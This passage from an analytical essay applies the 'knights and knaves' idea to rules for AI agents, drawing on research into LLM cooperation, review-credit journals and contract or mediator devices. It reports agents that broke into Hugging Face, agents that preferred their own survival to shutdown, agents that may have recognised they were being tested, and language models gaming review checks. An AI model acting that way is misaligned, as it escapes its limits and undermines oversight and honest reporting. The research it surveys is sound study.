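In the premises schemes and the matching grants, the same act serves both self-interest and altruism. The GP can't get the more valuable building without giving patients a better surgery. Performance pay links the two less closely, because a doctor can raise the measured result without helping the patient. A software registry could copy the stronger design by giving operators a free tool that stores downloaded packages locally and makes later work faster. Knaves would install it for the speed and knights to reduce the load on the registry, so the registry would not need to tell them apart.

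Real motives are usually mixed. Kendall (2001), in *Of Knights, Knaves and Merchants*, studied the motives of 50 providers of residential care for older people in England and sorted them into empathisers, professionals and income prioritisers, all of whom combined knightly and knavish motives in different proportions. The study supported robust policies but also found that providers had what it called a mercantile motive, the desire to own and control their businesses. Operators of AI agents may also want control, so a rule requiring them to give a platform their agents' instructions might drive away some who would have accepted a fee.

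Le Grand's *Knights and knaves return* (2010) sorts ways of running public services into trust, mistrust, voice and choice, each with its own assumption about the people who provide the service. His aim for policy also seems to have become more demanding since his 1997 article, in which a policy only has to work whatever the staff are like. A review published by Progressive Britain, a British political group, describes the object of his later book as a system that "helps the staff become knights".

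### Paying people for a sacrifice

The later book, *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy*, considers what happens when a policy pays knights for something they might have given freely. In Le Grand's account, knights value a helpful act partly because of the sacrifice it involves, but will refuse if the sacrifice is too great. A small payment makes the sacrifice bearable for more people while leaving enough of it for the act to remain a gift, so supply rises. A larger payment removes most of the sacrifice, and the satisfaction of making it, but is still too small to attract knaves, who only want the money, so supply may fall. Supply rises again once the payment is large enough to attract them.

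Suppose that working an evening shift means giving up free time worth £10 to each of 100 nurses. Thirty of them get satisfaction worth £12 from giving up the evening, 50 get satisfaction worth £6, and 20 get none. Suppose also that the satisfaction disappears if payment reduces a nurse's loss to less than £5.

| Payment | What a nurse gives up | Nurses who work |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10 | 30 |
| £5 | £5 | 80 |
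| £7 | £3 | 0 |
| £11 | nothing (gains £1) | 100 |

Real nurses differ in how much of a sacrifice they need to make, so supply would change less abruptly among them. But a successful trial of a small payment is no evidence that a bigger one will work better. The same could hold for a company that has its agents keep local copies of packages as a courtesy to the registry. A token discount from the registry might encourage the practice, but a moderate one might lead the company to see it as a trade that isn't worth making.

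The example of the nurses also shows a problem with the definitions. In a review of the book, the philosopher Mathias Risse describes the self-interest of Le Grand's knaves as covering "whatever people may care about". If self-interest is that broad, it is hard to say whether the 30 nurses are knights or knaves, since they give up an evening but get something they care about in return. The prosociality weight λ avoids this problem for AI agents because an agent's own payoff u excludes any satisfaction.

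### A two-part test

Le Grand's idea can be turned into a test for rules that govern AI agents. A rule passes if it meets both of these conditions:

1. If every agent has λ = 0, the outcome is acceptable.
2. If the agents have λ above 0, the outcome is no worse than it would be without the rule.

A rule that restrained knaves perfectly but made a population of knights worse off would satisfy Hume's maxim, which covers only the first condition. The earlier registry game shows the difference if we compare two knaves with two knights who have λ = 2. Suppose the registry can either introduce audits that reduce each agent's payoff by 0.25, with fines of 1.5 for defecting, or automatically block repeated downloads without reducing payoffs or blocking anything legitimate.

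| Rule | Each of two knaves earns | Each of two knights earns |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 2 |
| Audits and fines | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Free automatic block | 2 | 2 |

Only the automatic block meets both conditions. The audits meet Hume's condition, because they raise the knaves' earnings from 1 to 1.75, but they fail the second because each knight loses 0.25.

Taken strictly, the second condition excludes any rule that lowers earnings when everyone already behaves well, and most rules do. A designer with evidence about the population can relax the condition. If agents always meet their own type and a share q of the pairs are knaves, average earnings without a rule are 2 − q, so the audits are worth having once q exceeds a quarter. The strict test suits a designer who can't estimate q, and Le Grand thought policy-makers couldn't. The test also leaves out mixed pairs, in which a knight earns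 0 and a knave earns 3, and a designer should check those separately.

A similar threshold appears in mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it. In *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016) studied trade between a buyer who alone knows what a good is worth to them and a seller who alone knows what it costs to make. They worked out the rules that would earn the seller the most if everyone were selfish. Under these rules, a buyer who values the good highly earns the same whether or not they admit it, and the theory assumes they will tell the truth. In laboratory experiments, some of these buyers understated their valuation.

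The researchers attribute this to a dislike of unequal results. Suppose the buyer earns 2 either way, while the seller earns 6 if the buyer is truthful and 2 if not. A buyer who resents the seller's larger share can eliminate it by lying, without earning any less. Bierbrauer and colleagues then designed rules under which neither side's private information affects what the other earns, and the lying stopped. But these rules reduced the seller's profit from selfish buyers, so they are more profitable than conventional rules only if enough participants have social motives. The laboratory group had too few, and the conventional rules earned more.

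Bierbrauer and colleagues did better by protecting only the choices where people had actually lied. These rules earned the seller significantly more than the conventional ones. But designing them requires knowing which departures from selfishness to expect, so they only partly meet Le Grand's aim of making policy without knowing people's motives. In a second problem, the design of an income tax, the fully robust rules produced more welfare than the rival scheme, which even a few people with social motives were enough to undermine.

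The experiment also shows a limit of λ. An agent with positive λ would never understate its valuation in the example above, because telling the truth raises the total from 4 to 8. The buyers who lied were neither knights nor pure knaves. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up a similar dislike of unequal shares, so a rule that passes both conditions could still fail with these models.

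### Reviews as the price of publication

Törnberg proposes a rule for science carried out by AI agents that seems to meet both conditions, as part of a wider argument that making each model safe isn't enough. A population of agents has a collective capability (what it can accomplish) and a collective alignment (whether it stays within the purposes and limits that people have set). The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together well but were badly aligned. An institution can also improve one and damage the other, so he wants researchers to measure them separately.

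He draws seven principles from research on shared resources, organisations and how groups reach reliable conclusions. Those who use a common good should contribute to it, and those with authority should have to face appeals. Jobs with conflicting standards, such as judging whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves, should be separate. Reviewers should come from different operators and, if possible, different model families, and should record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. Corrections should earn rewards, as should new results. People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and should revise the rules as agents adapt to them.

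The principle of contribution matters in science because every manuscript needs reviewers, but careers depend mostly on writing papers. Professional norms and the labour of producing a paper used to keep writing and reviewing roughly in balance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that one researcher with a few AI subscriptions can now produce, in a few weeks, material for more papers than a typical researcher publishes in years. Reviewing already took more than 100 million hours in 2020. Under Törnberg's "evaluate-to-publish" system, operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and each submission uses up credits in proportion to the evaluation it needs.

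Without the rule, a knight reviews out of duty, while a knave submits papers and reviews nothing. If the journal can recognise an adequate review, the rule gives the knave a reason to review properly too. A careful review then serves both motives, much as the GP's new surgery did. The knight loses little, but an operator with no credits has to review before it can publish, and Törnberg lists barriers to entry among the system's risks.

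The rule breaks down if the journal cannot recognise an adequate review. Suppose a careful review takes 10 units of computing and a superficial one takes 1. The journal accepts every careful review but rejects a share d of the superficial ones, and an operator whose review fails tries again. Earning a credit through superficial reviews then takes 1 / (1 − d) units on average, which is less than a careful review takes unless the journal rejects more than 90 per cent of superficial reviews. If the journal also takes away one existing credit for each rejected review, the average rises to 1 / (1 − 2d) units and the threshold falls to 45 per cent.

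If it catches fewer, a population of knaves will publish as much as it likes and attach worthless reviews to every paper, so the rule fails the first condition. Knights may also be worse off than without the rule, because their papers go to reviewers who only want credits.

*Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) describes an information technology journal that uses review credits and several safeguards. A review must score the paper on five criteria and include at least 150 words of comments. The system rejects a review that recommends acceptance while giving the lowest score on any criterion. Authors rate how helpful each report was, careless reviewers get fewer invitations, and the journal can revoke credits. The word count and the consistency check might stop a lazy person, but a language model can pass both in seconds without engaging with the argument. Good ratings from authors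 are harder to get, though authors may prefer praise to a careful objection, and two operators could agree to rate each other highly.

Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but a second round adds work and may repeat the errors of the first. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' reports were far more alike than those of human reviewers, and that having a model rewrite a paper raised its scores significantly. The study gave its AI reviewers only one prompt, so more varied instructions might reduce the similarity. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* predicts that agents will review at least as well as most people, but capable reviewers can still miss the same errors.

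Rewarding reviewers for agreeing makes this worse. MoltResearch, a platform where AI agents publish and review research, requires each reviewer to stake at least 5 per cent of its reputation. Reviewers whose scores are close to the consensus and who receive helpful votes get the stake back with a 50 per cent bonus, while outliers lose it. This deters random scores, but a knave can run a common model, guess what the other reviewers will say and collect the bonus without reading closely. A knight that finds an error the others missed loses its stake, so the rule fails the second condition when an honest reviewer is most useful.

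Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that publishes its rules in a form agents can read and keeps a public log of decisions. The experiments he proposes could, for example, compare required and voluntary reviewing. He suggests measuring accuracy with manuscripts that contain known errors. A journal could also use these manuscripts for enforcement, by mixing them with real submissions and revoking the credits of operators whose reviews miss the errors. A knave would then have to read every paper, since any of them might be a test. But if one manuscript in ten were a test, knights would spend a tenth of their reviewing on tests instead of real submissions.

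## How AI agents behave when no rule enforces cooperation

Precautions such as planted manuscripts are worthwhile only if enough agents are knaves. Le Grand thought nobody had the evidence to say how many doctors or teachers were knaves. Evidence about AI agents is plentiful, because researchers can put the same language model into a social dilemma hundreds of times and count how often it cooperates. Published cooperation rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences between models, but some comes from the goals researchers gave the agents.

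### Assigned and default motives

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents play fishermen who share a lake, or members of a group who pay into a common pool. The rules of each game tell the agent to maximise its final payout. The agents readily broke public promises when doing so raised their payout. This isn't good evidence that the models are selfish, because an agent that breaks a promise under this instruction is obeying it. Even a model that would always cooperate without the instruction could do the same.

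The same caution applies to *Draining the Energy Commons*, whose agents had orders to keep their own households supplied, and to the prosocial agents of Huang and colleagues, who cooperated as instructed. An agent's behavior is more revealing when it fails to follow orders to help the group. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), for example, some models withheld information that they could have shared at no loss to themselves.

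To find out what a model does by default, researchers have to describe the rules and payoffs without telling it what to aim for. Even then, the description can suggest an answer. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where a group may lose its savings unless its members together pay enough to prevent the loss. If the prompt states the group's target and the number of rounds, an agent may divide one by the other and so look cooperative. Most models paid about this fair share even when the risk of loss was zero. Neither a knight nor a knave would pay in that case, because the payment protects nobody. When the researchers added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most of these payments fell.

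### Reasoning and free-riding in 2025

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, left out the goal and let their agents choose between two institutions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Each group had a common pool, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members, regardless of how much each had contributed. One group had no sanctions. Members of the other group received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave its target one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away.

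If all seven agents join the same group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, while the group gains 0.6. In a single round without sanctions, contributing is therefore the better choice only for an agent with λ above about 1.3. Sanctions can make contributing the better choice for a knave too, but someone has to pay to impose them, and a knave would rather leave that to others.

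The researchers compared conventional language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through many intermediate steps before they answer:

| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
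| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The first four models are conventional and the rest are reasoning models. People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. This affects earnings because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens.

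Groups of o1-mini gradually stopped contributing. One agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, a goal nobody had given it. The pattern is less clear within o3-mini, whose contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. But at the highest reasoning setting, its agents earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed. That figure and the one for o1-preview come from single runs, while the others are averages of five runs.

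Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, isolated the effect of reasoning by changing how a single model answered. GPT-4o could keep 100 points or put them into a project that doubled them and split the total among four players. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in about a third when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

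They also compared models from four developers in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the registry example's payoffs multiplied by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96, and its reasoning version in 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 100 trials without extended reasoning and 96 with it. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 trials without reasoning. More reasoning lowered cooperation in every family, but the choice of developer mattered at least as much.

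In repeated games, a model's behaviour also depended on which models it played with. In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent. Over ten rounds, o1 became somewhat more cooperative and GPT-4o much less cooperative, until the group's cooperation rate settled below 50 per cent. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but all-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups.

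### Newer models and the last round

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 later or cheaper models from seven developers in 38 games, without giving them a goal. All were similarly competent in auctions and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

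Google's rise began with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials. Affonso found that it never cooperated more than 18.5 per cent of the time in any round. Because that includes the first round, its opponents cannot explain the whole difference. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner and ran one round, whereas Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, changed the payoffs and announced ten rounds. Either study alone would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion about how cooperative the model is.

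Claude Opus 4.6 also shows that λ can misdescribe a cooperative agent. Affonso's standard game paid 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector, whose partner got 0. An agent with λ = 1 would do better by defecting against a cooperator (5 + 5 = 10, against 3 + 6 = 9) and by cooperating with a defector (0 + 5 = 5, against 1 + 2 = 3). Claude did the opposite, cooperating 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. No value of λ produces that pattern if the agent expects its partner to repeat its last move.

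Such reciprocity could still be selfish, since a patient knave returns cooperation so that others keep cooperating. The last round separates selfish from unselfish cooperation, because nobody can reward or punish what players do in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso could not rule out that Claude failed to work backwards from the end of the game. The evidence on the largest models is also weaker than the number of games suggests, because each model played only scripted opponents, once per combination of game and opponent.

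### What agents give up for their copies

People can only imagine cooperating with a copy of themselves, but operators run copies of AI agents every day. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treat copies of themselves. On a fictional platform, each agent earned credits for tasks, paid 10 credits a round for computing, and would shut down for good if its balance fell below zero. The agent chose between two packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent, and was told that there was no correct answer.

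In one test, an agent with 9 credits could earn one more and survive, or shut down and let the other agent have 10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted shutdown if the prompt called the other agent its "continuation", but almost never if the prompt called it a "fork". Both prompts otherwise described the other agent the same way, as an instance with the same model and the same memory of the conversation. Since the two words gave no strategic reason to choose differently, Perrault and Wilder attribute the gap to the model caring more about the other agent when the wording made it seem closer.

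Researchers tested whether agents had selfish reasons to cooperate by telling them that future partners would see their choices. Sol then gave up more credits to others, which suggests that some of its generosity was meant to build its reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. It already valued other agents' credits as highly as its own, whatever their relationship to it, and accepted its own shutdown to keep them running. It was less protective of an agent that, according to the prompt, had mostly spent its spare resources on video games.

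Both models departed from their default behaviour when the researchers gave them a motive by describing the platform in the prompt as a training exercise that rewarded accumulated credits. Sol became far less generous, even to most copies of itself. Fable began to favour its own copies over other agents.

Sol seems to have cared more about shared goals than a shared model. It valued credits as much as its own when they went to a continuation, a fork or an unrelated model with similar goals, but discounted credits that went to an agent running on the same model with a different history. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent from rival operators usually have different histories even if they run on the same model. Loyalty between them may therefore threaten Hume's plan of setting knaves against each other less than one might fear, though they would still share blind spots.

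Perrault and Wilder warn that current models have no "sticky" dispositions of this kind. The agents may also have recognised that they were being tested, a possibility GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19 per cent of its default answers. Agents' explanations were not a reliable guide to their motives either, because several shifts in Sol's behaviour left little trace in the summaries of its reasoning. Motives are similarly uncertain in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's account of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Perrault and Wilder point out that the public evidence cannot show whether those agents valued helping one another for its own sake.

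### A fishery whose agents write the rules

An agent can also ruin a shared resource without any selfish aim. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of language-model agents harvested from a common stock. According to a summary by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently exhausted the stock despite good intentions.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended the simulation so that agents could make their own laws. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round. The fish they leave double each round, up to the lake's capacity. After each harvest, agents may propose laws written as short computer programs. The simulation checks each proposal and puts it to a majority vote, and laws that pass run in every later round. Rehm ran each of eight models five times under every condition.

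With a capacity of 100, the lake could supply 50 units a round, and the agents needed only 35. Yet groups without laws got through all 12 rounds with no one starving in only 21 of 40 runs, compared with 30 for groups with laws. That improvement is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the capacity was cut to 56, the lake could feed four agents but not five. Groups with laws then succeeded in one of 40 runs, and groups without laws in none.

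Agents often proposed to save the group by removing members, but they voted these laws down. In seven of the eight models, agents supported their own proposals less often when the law turned out to remove them. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own bills 85 per cent of the time when the bill removed somebody else and 3 per cent when it removed them. This apparent self-interest was easy to change. When Rehm presented a fixed law to agents under severe scarcity, 34 per cent accepted their own removal. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

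The form of the ballot also had a large effect. Agents approved a removal 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent of the time when the same removal would happen in a future crisis. Most agents mentioned the removal when they explained their votes on the delayed version, so they had not overlooked it.

Extended reasoning raised the number of successful runs under severe scarcity from 1 to 11 out of 40, in every case because the group became smaller. The 2025 results therefore don't show that reasoning makes agents worse members of a group in general. In a one-round dilemma, a reasoning model calculates that defection is the better choice, but when a lake is shrinking it can work out that everyone will starve unless somebody acts. A common reserve of 100 units also led to 11 successes, and all five agents survived in ten of them.

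### Training against a world that does not react

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models can fail to cooperate because most AI training does not change in response to what the model does. A developer trains a model on a fixed body of text, improves it with a fixed measure of good answers and scores it on a fixed set of problems. Other people and other agents appear in training only as patterns to predict, so the model learns to exploit regularities as if they would last.

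The patterns that AI agents learn to exploit do not last after release. Trivedi and colleagues imagine booking agents that learn to make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and on a Friday evening hundreds of people cannot get a table even though many are empty. This happens although each agent did its task well. The harder an agent exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change the behaviour that produced it. Trivedi and colleagues call this property self-undermining and expect it to worsen as models improve.

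Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a better model could not simply predict how others will adapt, because no past data describe a world containing the new system, and people change their behaviour when they know that something is predicting it. They add that a society which expects to contest important decisions would not accept a system that settled them by prediction, however accurate. They accept that competition can weed out agents that nobody wants to deal with if partners meet repeatedly and can recognise each other, which AI agents often cannot.

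The experimental record fits this argument only in part. Claude's frontier models cooperated more often than people do in comparable games, and GPT-4o did so in 2025. Trivedi and colleagues could fairly object that Affonso's scripted opponents don't learn, so his test has the same defect as the training. But training on group outcomes may not fix the problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards. In a public goods game without punishment, its contributions peaked at 81 per cent of what it had, fell to 31 per cent after 50 more training steps, and only partly recovered. With punishment, they stayed near the maximum. In a game with teams, the pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1 per cent of the tokens. The share that agents kept for themselves rose from 20 per cent to about half, and some of the rest went to their own team. Training on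 collective rewards may therefore produce agents that at best help their own team and act as knaves towards everyone else.

### From a test score to a rule

A rule-maker who tests the agents on a platform and writes rules to match may be misled, because details they would never think to record can change the results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, yet cooperation changed substantially. The effect depended on the language of the prompt. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when prompted with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one, so even assigning an agent a motive may not have the intended effect.

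Cooperation also depends on how the game is worded and whom an agent thinks it is playing with. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that describing the same payoffs in moral terms raised cooperation. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), telling an agent that the other player resembles it can raise cooperation. A platform's interface, including its forms and prices, supplies all of these cues, so a model that scored well in a laboratory could behave differently on the platform.

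Hume's judgment that the maxim is "false in fact" is right about many of these models but wrong about others, such as GPT-5 Nano. As advice, the maxim is better supported for AI agents than it was for Hume's politicians, because it no longer depends on a low view of anyone's character. A change of instructions is enough to make an agent a knave. A platform open to all should therefore expect some knaves, whatever its tests show. But the same tests also give reason to expect many knights, and a rule that ignores the knights may waste cooperation they would have given freely.

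Le Grand's claim that nobody knows the motives of those whom a policy affects is too strong for an operator that runs its own agents, because it knows the model and the prompt and can test them together on the real task. The claim does hold for somebody who writes rules for strangers' agents, and more testing would only partly help, because the agents' behaviour can change. Suppose a registry finds that a fifth of the model-and-prompt pairs its users run are knaves. Audits in the earlier example were worthwhile only if more than a quarter were knaves, so the registry does without them. Then a developer updates a model behind a tenth of the pairs, turning them from knights into knaves. Knaves now make up 30 per cent, and the registry needs audits. Such a change is plausible given Affonso's figures, in which cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. Testing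 again after each release would catch it, but operators can also change how their agents behave by editing the prompt, and they don't announce those edits.

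## Rules that make cooperation pay for selfish agents

If the registry's rules made cooperation the most profitable choice, edits to an agent's prompt would matter much less, because an agent whose operator had turned it into a knave would still cooperate. This is the strictest form of Hume's approach, in which the designer assumes that every agent has λ = 0 and changes the payoff of each action, without trying to find out which agents deserve trust.

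*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to give selfish agents a reason to cooperate: repeated play, reputation, mediation and contracts. People have long used all four with one another. Each leaves an agent free to act as it could before, and none adds or removes money, as a subsidy or a fine kept by the registry would. Conversation alone doesn't work, because two knaves who can only exchange promises or hear a third party's advice before they choose still each earn more by defecting.

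### Four devices in the registry game

In the registry game, mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. Suppose first that the same two agents play repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. The agents can expect five rounds, so cooperating throughout earns 10 on average. Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the four that follow, or 7. A knave therefore cooperates, and would do so as long as the chance of another round was at least one-half. The agents must not know which round is the last, because a knave would defect in it. Expecting that, a knave would also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start.

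Reputation extends this to agents that change partners. Each agent sees its new partner's record and refuses to cooperate with a cheat. But a record of defections does not distinguish a cheat from an agent that punished one. Suppose A cheats B, and C later defects against A to punish it. When D meets C, it sees only that C defected, and may punish C. To avoid this, D needs to know whom C was playing and what that partner had done before. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested one version that showed the partner's own record and another that also showed the records of the partner's past partners.

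A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its choice. The mediator announces its plan in advance. In the registry game, a good plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate and to defect for the client if only one does. The table gives A's earnings:

| | B delegates | B cooperates alone | B defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
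| **A defects alone** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than acting alone and defecting, and it is better when B delegates too. This depends on the mediator's plan. One of the study's sample prompts describes a mediator that cooperates for its client even if the other player has not delegated. A knave facing a client of that mediator would act alone, defect and earn 3.

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose both agents sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other an amount t, and that software collects the payment automatically. If both defect, the two payments cancel out:

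| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **A defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Suppose a contract makes a defector pay t to a cooperator. If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases once t is above 1, so a payment of 1.5 is enough. The payment has to exceed the 1 that a defector gains, but it doesn't have to cover the 2 that the victim loses. A contract can also reward cooperators, with or without charging defectors, as long as the reward and the charge add up to more than 1. Knaves have a reason to sign because they earn 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

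### An equilibrium among others

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some combination of actions in a game would leave every player better off than a Nash equilibrium does, each of the four devices can make that combination an equilibrium. For repeated play and reputation, this holds if another round is likely enough and, for reputation, if agents can also see the records of their partners' partners. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that it does not rely on threats an agent would rather not carry out. If agents see only a limited number of past rounds, or only their partners' own records, the theorem guarantees only an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

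The theorem does not rule out worse equilibria, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under every device. If all the other agents defect whatever happens, refuse every contract and never delegate, a single agent gains nothing by doing otherwise.

Universal defection is easier to escape with contracts or a good mediator than with repeated play. Suppose a population plays repeatedly, and some agents always defect while others cooperate until their partner defects. With five expected rounds, two cooperative agents earn 10 each when they meet. A cooperative agent earns 4 against a defector, which earns 7, and two defectors earn 5 each. The cooperative agents do better on average only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. Contracts have no such threshold. An agent that signs, and defects whenever its partner refuses to sign, earns 2 from other signers and 1 from refusers,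 while a refuser earns 1 from everybody. Even a few signers therefore do better than the rest, and the same is true of agents that delegate to a good mediator.

### Six models told to maximise their points

To see whether language models would use the devices, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each agent to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels so that the wording would not suggest cooperation.

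The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the registry payoffs and three other games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise, the lower seller earns 2 more than the lower number, and the higher seller earns 2 less than the lower number. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both choose 2. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

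Every combination of models played three times under each device, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random. Each model made 8,586 decisions. In the mediation and contract games, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, all the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The table gives average earnings over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. A score of 0.59 therefore does not mean that agents cooperated 59 per cent of the time.

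| Device | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues take this as evidence that recent models fail to cooperate by default, but the agents were told to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* is still a good test of rules for knaves, because nearly all its agents behaved as knaves without such a device.

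Cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four devices, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such different scores. The scores differ partly because some devices leave more to the agents' judgment than others. Once an agent has signed a good contract, it only needs to compare two numbers. An agent that relies on reputation has to interpret a stranger's past and guess how others will interpret its own. In the reputation games, uncertainty about other players appeared in 58 per cent of the agents' explanations. The agents consistently punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record was of little benefit to an agent.

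Other results suggest that the agents did not use reputation as the theory describes. They earned less with the fuller records, which the theorem requires, than with the simple ones. Agents should care more about their reputations when more rounds are likely to follow. Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, average earnings per round fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, which might explain the first result but not the second. They contrast the low scores with an experiment in which people tended to give more when passing help on to somebody new than when returning it to the person who had helped them.

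Mediators and contracts worked partly because the agents were fairly good at designing them. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, as did 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models found this much harder in the trust game, where only Claude succeeded more than about two-thirds of the time. Since the players voted, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen lowered the score for mediation because they often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

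Agents' earnings can be unequal in ways an average doesn't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, while Claude scored 0.56. Gemini's score was more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, which is possible because a contract moves earnings from one agent to another. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although the results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

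### Selection with and without a device

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which types that earn more become more common. The types here are the six language models, and the calculation represents users who switch to whichever model has earned the most. It starts with equal shares and runs for 1,000 steps. Each step multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × earnings), then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent.

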